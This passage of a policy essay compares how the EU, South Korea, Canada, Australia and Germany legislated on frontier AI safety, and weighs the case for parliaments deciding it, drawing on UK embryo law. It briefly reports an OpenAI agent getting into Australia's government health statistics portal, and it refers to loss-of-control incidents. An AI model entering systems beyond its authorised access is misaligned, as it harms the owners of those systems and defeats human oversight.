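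The House has not decided who would lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and get it onto a committee's schedule.

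## What other parliaments have done

The European Parliament and South Korea's National Assembly have passed laws that put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. Canada and Australia proposed AI rules and then abandoned them. The German Bundestag has mostly left the subject to the European Union.

### How much parliaments talk about AI

The largest comparison of what legislators say about AI deals with its effects on work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation in each language and found 19,411 speeches, about 1.3% of the total. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the 5,317 that connected AI with jobs, wages, skills or working conditions, without showing it the speaker's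 party. The model also recorded whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response they wanted.

The researchers checked these classifications against human ones. The model and the lead coder agreed on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement with a second coder was 85.8% on another 190 speeches, many chosen because they were hard to classify. The classifications are accurate enough to support the broad totals, though the totals leave out any speech that the first search missed.

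Adopting AI and investing in it made up 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed, compared with 21.8% for regulation or restriction, 20.6% for training and 2.3% for compensating people who lose out. Lost jobs and income accounted for 53.1% of the talk about threats, and control over workers for 19.5%. The largest group of calls for regulation, 36.1%, concerned copyright and the creative and media industries.

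Party was a good predictor of legislators' views on AI and jobs. Radical-left speakers described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear position, while centre-right and radical-right speakers mostly described it as an opportunity. But party predicted very little in the House of Lords debate on a superintelligence moratorium, so legislators' views on AI and jobs may not predict their views on losing control of AI.

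The study cannot show how much parliaments discuss loss of control, because it analysed only speeches about work. A speech about superintelligence would count only if it also mentioned something like jobs or skills. The speeches come from full sittings of lower or single chambers, which excludes the House of Lords and select committees. The collection ends before the Hugging Face incident and leaves out South Korea and the European Parliament.

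Speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. The share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8% over the same period, so speeches about work accounted for about 60% of the overall increase. Some of the rest may have been about safety, but nobody has counted how much.

Broader counts also mix AI safety with other AI topics. *Policy and Governance*, from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3% from 2023. That total does not separate speeches about deepfakes from speeches about human extinction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts AI laws passed by G20 countries between 2016 and 2025. The United States comes first with 25 and South Korea second with 17, while Germany has 5, Australia 2 and Canada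 1. Congress has passed none of its main frontier safety bills, so a high count does not show that a country has regulated frontier AI.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which the organisation keeps up to date, describes AI activity in 68 countries. Of the first 29 entries in alphabetical order, from Algeria to Jamaica, 15 mention deepfakes and none mentions superintelligence or loss of control. Ecuador's entry comes closest, with participants in a 2025 discussion of an AI bill saying that AI should not function as an autonomous power. The entries are short summaries, so they may omit subjects that were raised. Canada's, for example, does not mention the lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign there.

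### The European Union's duties on the largest models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly according to its use, with strict rules for high-risk purposes such as recruitment. Under the draft, developers of general models were expected only to cooperate with the companies that built products on those models. To become law, the draft needed approval from the elected European Parliament and from the Council, where ministers from the member states meet.

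*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how developers' duties grew during the negotiations. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. It extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI but left the details for later, and developers could avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses. Parliament was working more slowly, so its members had time to take the new models into account. In June 2023 they voted to make developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Developers would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove.

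EU member states disagreed about rules on foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed a code of conduct instead, with sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted two tiers of duties, with heavier ones for the most powerful models. The Commission had also proposed two tiers, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that published its own compromise text.

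Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence, blames the opposition largely on two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover uses of AI rather than models. The German government took the same position. The timing fits the group's account, but ministers may already have wanted European competitors to the American companies, and it is impossible to tell from the number of meetings who persuaded whom.

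Supporters of the duties included Yoshua Bengio, the Ada Lovelace Institute and a European association of small technology businesses. Small businesses that build products on other companies' models cannot inspect or repair those models, so a law that exempted models would have left these businesses responsible for faults they could not fix. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* also argued against regulating only finished products, since companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models. In an open letter, experts asked European governments not to let the companies regulate themselves, as Davies (2023) reported for Euronews.

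ControlAI, then a few weeks old, joined the campaign. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* overstates the group's role by claiming to have "defeated" the exemption. Parliament had voted for duties four months before the group existed, and Spain and the Commission already supported stricter rules for the top tier. The campaign may have helped them keep to those positions.

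Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to do adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

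The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model. Under the ban bill in the US Congress, crossing the same threshold would trigger a pause rather than the testing, reporting and security work required in Europe.

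The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". By 2026 the European Commission listed loss of control among the dangers that developers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). European legislators thus brought the control of AI into law without having to define superintelligence.

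### The first months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test models itself and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain's AISI has none of these powers.

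A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but it must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

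The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some questions were about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). A company that misleads the Commission can be fined. Dame Chi Onwurah had also asked about incidents in September, but she could only question a British minister.

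Two members of the European Parliament joined researchers and campaign groups that month in an open letter calling for full enforcement, in which they asked the Commission to follow its questions with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build up its ability to check those declarations. The Act is also harder to apply to models still in research or testing, because its duties cover models that a developer puts on the European market. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased.

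The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. In June 2026 Parliament and the Council approved a package of amendments called the Omnibus. It moved the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, education, credit and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for medical devices, toys and other products with AI built in will apply from August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these rules would have applied. The National Law Review notes that the duties on systemic risk kept their original timetable.

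Campaigners said the package reflected lobbying by large technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). Lobbying may explain part of the delay, but legislators left the systemic-risk duties unchanged, and those fall mostly on the same companies. In Britain, critics worry that attention to extreme risks will crowd out action on everyday harms. The Omnibus gives that worry some support, because Europeans now have enforceable rules on loss of control but must wait until the end of 2027 for most protections against biased recruitment tools.

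### South Korea puts safety into an industrial law

South Korean legislators passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, while the president was suspended after his brief declaration of martial law. A committee had merged 19 bills to produce it. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it is about helping the industry grow. Stanford HAI describes it as the legal basis for the government's AI strategy and support measures, and for standards that encourage public trust.

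The safety duties take up one article. They apply to developers whose systems pass a computing threshold that the government set by decree. They overlap with the European safety duties.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ training operations | 10²⁶ training operations |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Identify and reduce risks over the system's whole life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, send the results to the science ministry |
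| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| Enforcement | Since August 2026 | No fines for at least the first year |

The higher threshold makes a considerable difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above the European threshold but well below the Korean one. The fine is also too small to worry a frontier developer, and the ministry can fine a company that neglects its safety duties only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem.

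The duty may still be useful because the ministry is legally entitled to receive a developer's risk assessment. Foreign companies above a certain size must also appoint a representative in the country, so officials have someone to contact. But fines are suspended until at least January 2027, so the Act's first year will provide little evidence of how companies would act if they could be fined.

Japan's parliament passed an even lighter AI law in 2025. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the law lets the government investigate the misuse of AI, name the companies involved and recommend corrections. Companies may comply to protect their reputations, but the law gives ministers no power to fine those that do not.

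### Canada's bill and its committees

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have made companies identify and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with criminal penalties for some reckless uses, but it left ministers to define "high-impact" later. The Commons industry committee was still working on the bill when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, had the session ended in January 2025. The bill lapsed, along with all other unfinished government bills.

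Mark Carney's government, elected that spring, did not bring the bill back. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. Since the second half of 2025, the Commons ethics committee has held hearings on the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. In February 2026 its members questioned non-profit groups, academics and Solomon about the country's AI strategy and future rules.

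About 30 lawmakers support ControlAI's Canadian campaign. If they all sit in the federal Parliament, they hold about 7% of its 448 seats, close to the share of Westminster lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign there. Neither country has since passed an AI safety law, but Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders endorsed. Like Andy Burnham, the Canadian government has moved faster on an international arrangement than on domestic duties.

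### Australia's guardrails

Australia came closer than Canada to proposing rules for frontier models. In March 2024 the Senate set up a committee on adopting AI, which held six public hearings. That September Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. They would have applied to high-risk uses and to general-purpose models. In November the committee also recommended legislation on high-risk uses.

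Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with catastrophic risks, coordinated a campaign called Australians for AI Safety, in which experts and members of the public asked the government for an AI safety institute and an AI Act. Husic lost his cabinet post after the election in May 2025. The government announced the institute that November, and a week later published a National AI Plan that dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators.

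It is hard to say how much credit the charity deserves for the institute, because Australia had already agreed at the Seoul summit to work with other countries on AI safety science and was one of the few participants without an institute of its own. Australia's arrangement resembles Britain's with AISI.

An OpenAI agent has since got into the Australian government's health statistics portal, giving the government its own experience of loss of control. A duty to report incidents would have been an obvious response, but there is little evidence on whether the incident has reopened the debate about guardrails.

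### Germany leaves it to Brussels

The Bundestag took up AI early, setting up a commission in 2018 to study it. The commission's 2020 report influenced later policy. Since then, members have considered deepfakes and the use of AI in public administration, and have questioned ministers about AI skills in schools and dependence on foreign suppliers. Chueri and Törnberg place Germany among the countries whose legislators were most likely to describe AI as an opportunity for work. They cite the Left party's 2025 argument for public rules to protect workers as one example of the opposite view.

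Germany influenced frontier safety most through its government, which resisted the proposed EU duties on AI models in 2023. Those duties are now EU law, so the Bundestag cannot replace them with its own, and the AI Office in Brussels enforces them. German legislators decide which national bodies will supervise other uses of AI. In October 2025 the Federal Council, which represents the states, asked for unified federal supervision and, in the long term, a joint European authority.

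ControlAI has made little headway in Germany. In April 2026 its German campaign page listed one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. The statement on the page said that protecting Germans from superintelligence must be a national priority and that "Canada should negotiate" an international ban. ControlAI had evidently copied the text from its Canadian campaign without fully adapting it. One supporter on an unfinished page is too little evidence to judge whether the British method would work in the Bundestag.

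Sweden's parliament seems to have been similarly quiet. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. The paper describes the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI while the EU led on regulation. Newspaper articles are only indirect evidence of what legislators do, and these predate most of the events that brought superintelligence into British debates.

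### Why the results differ

Timing is the simplest explanation for why legislatures differed, but at most a partial one. The European Parliament was already considering a suitable bill when ChatGPT appeared, so its members could add requirements for AI models without starting again. Canada's Parliament also had a bill at the time but never passed it.

It seems to matter whether an AI bill can survive a change of mind by ministers. The European Parliament negotiates with the Council as an equal, and no prime minister can withdraw its bills or end its session. In November 2023 three of the largest member states opposed binding duties on models, but Parliament still obtained some. In Canada and Australia the proposals came from ministers. When a new government or minister lost interest, committees could keep holding hearings but could not pass a law alone. Much the same happened to Labour's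 promised AI bill in Britain. South Korea got its law because the parties agreed on it. Agreement was easier because most of the text supported industry and the safety duties were light.

Market size helps to explain how strict the laws are. A developer that leaves the EU gives up hundreds of millions of customers, so the Commission can threaten large fines. Australian or Canadian ministers have more reason to fear that a company will withhold its models. South Korea is also a mid-sized market, but it passed a law with small fines and a high threshold.

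Campaigning does not explain which countries have laws. ControlAI has the most supporters in Britain and Canada, which have no frontier safety law, and hardly any in Germany, where one applies. But this comparison is unfair to ControlAI, because negotiators had agreed the European duties a year before the group began briefing British legislators, and the Korean Act passed only months after those briefings started. With so few countries to compare, none of these explanations is secure. A better test would be whether any legislature that campaigners have reached since then passes a law its government did not already want.

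## Arguments for and against deciding AI safety in parliament

The European Parliament and South Korea's National Assembly voted on what the largest AI developers must do. Most other legislatures have left that to ministers, to the developers or to another country's law. Whether a parliament should decide is a separate question from what it should decide. For example, someone who wants superintelligence banned may prefer ministers to ban it by treaty, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may want MPs to vote so that they can reject restrictions.

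Developers, ministers who make agreements with them, expert regulators or international bodies could decide AI safety instead of Parliament. They all have weaknesses too, so an objection to Parliament matters only if one of them would do better. Doing nothing leaves the decision to any developer that no law restrains.

### Accepting a risk for other people

The philosopher Mary Warnock, whose inquiry proposed the 14-day rule for embryo research, wrote in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985) that "there is no such thing as a moral expert". Her inquiry could sort out the facts and explain the arguments on each side, but ministers then had to choose a position and persuade Parliament. The same reasoning applies to AISI's researchers, who can measure a danger but have no special authority to decide how much of it everyone else should live with. Verity Harding, a former head of policy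 at Google DeepMind, told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone".

However, experts on AI risk may disagree mainly about facts and predictions rather than values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI since 2018. They used language models to split each argument into its premises, matched optimists' arguments about existential risk with pessimists', and looked for where each pair diverged. About 40% of these disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who urged MPs and peers to ban superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards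 to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure, which are questions MPs cannot settle by voting.

Even if experts agreed on a forecast, people could still disagree about what to do. Suppose every expert agreed that a planned training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people, and that the finished model would save 100 lives by speeding up medical research. The run would kill 10 people on average (10,000 ÷ 1,000), so anyone who only counts lives would go ahead, but someone who thinks a company may not risk people's lives without their consent would refuse. LeCun and Yampolskiy can both call extinction unacceptable and still disagree about how small a chance of it to accept.

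The case for parliament is therefore strongest when it sets the limit and decides who must prove what while the experts disagree, but weak when it judges whether a particular model exceeds that limit. The House of Lords, which held many of the British debates on superintelligence, lacks the democratic authority of the Commons because its members are not elected.

### What only a law can do

The developers make a good case that they cannot slow down alone. Dario Amodei argued in September that AI companies should pace their progress so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman backed him, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as The Jakarta Post reported. These men run competing companies, so each can want everyone to slow down but have good reason not to go first. If they privately agreed to hold back products, they might break competition law, which restricts such agreements between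 rivals. A statute would avoid both problems for the companies it covers.

According to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, Baroness Berger told peers that Britain already regulates medical research and weapons manufacturing, and that AI likewise needs independent testing before and after deployment. The best reply is that a company sometimes holds back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI was applying its own standard, which its rivals did not have to follow.

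The business committee argues for a law because, without one, nobody can make a company open a model to inspectors or report a failure. The Trump administration complicated this argument a little in June, when it used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Governments can sometimes stretch an old law to stop a model. The argument for a new law is that it lets legislators decide in advance when ministers may use the power and how a company can appeal.

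Parliament also makes people give their reasons in public. When Warnock's inquiry reported in 1984, the government told MPs that the inquiry's vital task had been to set out the issues clearly, reach reasoned judgements and define limits, and that others now had to make their views known (Hansard, 1984). A testing agreement between a company and AISI doesn't require anyone to give reasons in public, and ministers will not confirm which models AISI has received.

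Secrecy is sometimes useful, however, because a full account of a working jailbreak would help attackers. Public debate also can't make speakers candid, and companies may tell a friendly institute things that they would not say at a hearing. But Parliament can debate how much risk to allow without publishing instructions for causing harm, and its Intelligence and Security Committee already examines the work of the security services in private.

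### What legislators know about AI

The evidence that many legislators know little about AI is fairly consistent, though much of it is thin or old. For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Voters have since replaced many of those MPs, and the survey didn't test how much they actually knew. But ControlAI's staff later found that most of the members they briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI.

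Most of the 40 Ohio state legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 used AI in their legislative work, but confusion persisted over how to regulate it and who should do so, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff and found widespread misconceptions about AI, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026). In the same account, someone from the UK Parliament estimated that about a third of staff and members there dismissed AI as hype.

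The objection also applies to the alternatives. Verdict reported that fewer than one in ten MPs in the 2023 survey thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. Developers know far more, but they have the most to lose from an unfavourable decision.

Legislators' ignorance may matter less if they learn before they vote. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) compared how well legislators and the public understood the budgetary effects of policy proposals. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and they were no better than the public at learning from expert research. But their beliefs did improve when they received it, and by the time they voted on bills, they seemed to rely on accurate information. The researchers attributed this to legislative institutions and procedures.

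That result is encouraging, but AI safety is a harder case. A budget office can estimate a bill's cost for members, but there is no agreed probability that a model will escape control. Members need someone to explain why the experts disagree and to tell them whether a company's witness has left anything out.

In 1963 US Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" they were meant to assess. Congress set up its own advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, and it produced about 750 studies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts that many people found its work balanced and authoritative, while others called it slow, costly or biased. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created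 it.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying last year, although not all of that concerned AI. Without the office, members rely partly on briefings that companies sponsor. The Government Accountability Office has taken on part of the work, with a team of more than 100.

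Britain's version is much smaller. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has 13 permanent staff and can write about 30 major briefings a year on all of science, each taking three to six months. Bennett (2026), who runs the office, reports in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that its research was cited in 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings from January to July 2025. Those citations show that people used the research, but not that it led to better decisions. POST avoids making recommendations so that members of every party can trust it.

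Germany kept its technology assessment office, TAB, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out, quickly enough to be useful. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* describes how the office explained the new systems, their possible uses and their limitations. But the Bundestag still left frontier AI to the EU, so good advice is not enough to make a parliament act.

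### Campaigners in a poorly informed chamber

Warnock also wrote that when moral questions are left to public debate, the people most certain of their views tend to be the loudest, so politicians may mistake the opinions of "the committed and the fanatical" for those of an unsure majority. Members who know little about a subject are especially prone to this mistake. When Iqbal Mohamed opened the Westminster Hall debate on AI safety, he thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare and encouraged every MP to read the briefing the group had sent them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

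To test what catches legislators' attention, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Engagement, measured by clicks on links and by webinar sign-ups and attendance, was 28% higher for expert information and 34% higher for stories than in the control group. The researchers treated the two as equally effective. A campaigner with a story can therefore get a hearing as easily as an expert with data. But legislators who click on a link may not support a bill, and industry can use the same method, since emails about technological competition drew as much engagement as emails about ethics.

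Academics in Britain are badly placed to correct the balance. The University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making* reports that they had less influence on Parliament than charities did, partly because universities rarely took the initiative. Slides from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology also mention a habit of relying on individual experts instead of bodies of evidence. The human rights committee, for example, heard from Yampolskiy and Ethan Mollick, and a different pair of professors might have left members with a very different impression.

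Outside groups would still have influence if the decision were made elsewhere. Industry has had far more meetings with British ministers than campaigners have, and a lobbyist needs to persuade fewer people in a department than in a chamber of 650 MPs. Opponents can also answer an argument made in Parliament, but not one made in a meeting they never hear about. So the worry about capture is mainly a reason to give members better independent advice.

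A risk more specific to legislatures is that AI safety may become a party issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulating AI rose significantly among local policymakers in 2023, but that Republicans were consistently less supportive. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which new evidence would do little to change. British legislators' party membership has not yet predicted their views on superintelligence. If that changes, ministers may find it harder to agree on limits that will survive an election.

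### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a dilemma that applies to almost every argument about timing. Early on, a government can easily change how people develop a technology, but it does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and the public depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

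Parliaments face a dilemma over when to legislate on AI. In 2018, peers saw AI that played arcade games and could not have drafted sensible rules for today's models. Now, ministers who cut off a dangerous model might also weaken the cyber-defences of firms that rely on it.

Fast progress makes the dilemma worse. In June 2026, Bergamini (2026) warned the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* that efforts to bring AI under democratic governance were falling behind. In AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, if a law took 18 months from the start of drafting to come into force, models would by then be able to reliably complete tasks about 12 times as long (18 ÷ 5 = 3.6 doublings, and 2^3.6 ≈ 12).

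Some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. A list of dangerous abilities or a computing threshold may be out of date within a year, but a duty to report serious incidents within a week would still make sense if models were 12 times as capable. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting lasting duties in the statute and leaving out figures that change.

Before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak gave the same lack of knowledge as a reason not to rush into regulation. Researchers still have no accepted test for whether a future system would escape control. The lack of a test is a strong objection to a criminal offence that depends on one, but a weak objection to making companies provide information. Measurement is immature partly because outsiders can't see most of the relevant failures, and researchers would have more to measure if companies had to report them.

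Acting early may also favour companies that are already large, as Lord Young warned, because they can better afford lawyers and audits. Drafters can limit this effect by applying duties only to the biggest developers, as several American bills do. They can't remove it, since a successful start-up would face those duties just as it began to compete with the leaders.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later. For AI, that sometimes favours acting early, because parliament can repeal a reporting duty that proves useless, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them. Parliament can also repeal a licensing system, but less easily, because companies and officials build their work around it and then resist changing it.

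### How Parliament dealt with embryo research

Britain's embryo law is the best-known case of Parliament setting a limit on a new technology and leaving an expert body to apply it. Warnock's inquiry reported in 1984, Parliament passed the law in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in 1991.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbids anyone to create, keep or use an embryo without a licence. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, an early sign that the body is taking shape. The Act treats this as happening no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting time in storage. The regulator, the HFEA, can therefore decide whether to license a 10-day experiment but can't approve a 15-day one, however valuable the research.

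Warnock admitted that the exact number of days in the 14-day limit on embryo research was arbitrary. She wanted a limit that was easy to check, and explained that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). Her committee also considered enforcement. It recommended licensing sperm donation instead of banning it, because women could inseminate themselves at home and the police could gather evidence only by intruding on private life. But it wanted to criminalise commercial surrogacy agencies, which officials could find because agencies have to attract customers. AI laws follow the same logic when they put duties on a few large developers and cloud companies instead of on everyone with a computer.

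The arrangement has lasted. In his 2024 speech *The Embryo and the Regulator*, the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, described the bargain as letting scientists do their work so long as it was tightly regulated, and he thought it still had wide support. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, also gives some evidence of safety, reporting incidents in fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024–25.

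But the Act has become dated. According to the same briefing, Parliament last amended it in 2008, and the way the HFEA regulates has not changed since 1990. The number of patients rose from about 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023. The HFEA can suspend a clinic's licence but can't fine it, and some online fertility services fall outside its powers. The HFEA asked for reforms in 2023, and PoliticsHome reports that the government has still not formally replied.

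Parliament's slowness is only part of the explanation. When peers debated the Act in June 2026, one supporter of reform acknowledged a risk that legislators would "pile in with restrictions" once they reopened it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). People who value an existing law may therefore prefer to leave its faults uncorrected. An AI law could go unamended for the same reason, and its faults would probably show much sooner.

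Fertility clinics also offer a little evidence on whether regulation helps large firms. In the 1990s a typical clinic belonged to the health service or to its own doctors. Most are now private, and many belong to larger groups. Licensing costs may have contributed to this change, but so may the growth of privately funded treatment, which now makes up 73% of the total. The HFEA's figures don't show how much either contributed.

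The embryo research precedent is least useful for setting the limit itself. An embryo at 14 days has reached much the same stage whoever grew it, so a number of days remains a good measure of development. The number of operations used to train a model is a less lasting measure of its capability, because better methods produce more capable models from the same computation. When Parliament adopted the 14-day limit, embryologists could not come near it, so it barely restricted them, whereas any useful limit on frontier AI would restrict developers from the start. Embryologists can now grow embryos past 14 days, and the HFEA has recommended allowing research up to 28 days, case by case.

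### Foreign developers and everyday harms

Ministers often object that a British law would not bind the American and Chinese companies that build most frontier models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that much of the world has adopted the embryo rule, but that rule prohibited nothing scientists were able to do at the time, and a foreign laboratory that broke it put nobody in Britain at risk. By contrast, a country that copied a strict AI limit might lose investment, and a foreign developer that ignored the limit could harm people everywhere.

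Foreign companies are beyond the reach of a national parliament, which is a serious reason not to expect too much of a national law. But it is a poor reason to leave the decision to ministers or a national regulator, because foreign companies are equally beyond their reach. It supports seeking an international agreement, which countries would still need domestic laws to put into effect.

The complaint that extreme risks crowd out present harms is more specific to parliaments, because debating time is limited. Baroness Stowell's committee made this complaint about ministers in 2024. An example from Parliament is the 2008 debate on embryo law, when members spent time on hybrid embryos, which contain both human and animal material. Thompson called them a scientific dead end and thought they had not been worth the time. Members could not have known this then, and they cannot know in advance whether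 any speculative danger will be worth debating.

Koçak and colleagues' results give the complaint some further support. In their sample, disagreements about AI companions and human relationships depended more on values and definitions than disagreements about extinction did, although there were too few cases to be sure. If Parliament's special authority is over values, chatbots that act as friends may deserve more of its time than forecasts about superintelligence. The counterargument is that legislators can correct a mistake about companions next year, but might not get a second chance with a system nobody could control. A permanent regulator would help with both, because Parliament would not need a new debate each time a harm appeared.

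### Laws that can change

A framework law is meant to avoid the Collingridge dilemma. Parliament writes the purpose, main duties and outer limits into the statute. Ministers or a regulator fill in details, such as a computing threshold, which they can change without a new Act.

Embryo law shows how much depends on which decisions parliament makes itself and which it leaves to a regulator. Parliament has used regulations under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act to lengthen storage periods and, in 2015, to allow a treatment that prevents serious inherited disease. But rules that name particular techniques exclude anything invented later. The regulator, the HFEA, complained in *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) that a new method would be illegal even if it worked better. It proposed putting principles in the Act and choosing the techniques itself.

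Opponents of the HFEA's later proposals saw this kind of flexibility as a way to bypass Parliament. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* objects to giving the regulator more discretion, and claims that "future-proofing" the Act could end the 14-day rule. Their worry also applies to AI, because the main reason for involving Parliament is that elected representatives should decide how much risk is acceptable, and a vague framework gives that decision back to officials.

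One answer is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The 1990 Act partly does this, since regulations can prohibit further uses of embryos but no licence can allow their use past 14 days. The FRONTIER Act in Congress does the opposite with its computing threshold, which the responsible official could raise but not lower. The official could exempt more models without Congress, but would need Congress to change the law before covering smaller models that had become dangerous.

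Delegation also weakens scrutiny. MPs normally can't amend regulations, and they almost never reject them. Ministers may also leave a power unused, as they have with the AI provisions of the Crime and Policing Act. Parliament can prevent this by requiring ministers to make the first regulations by a fixed date.

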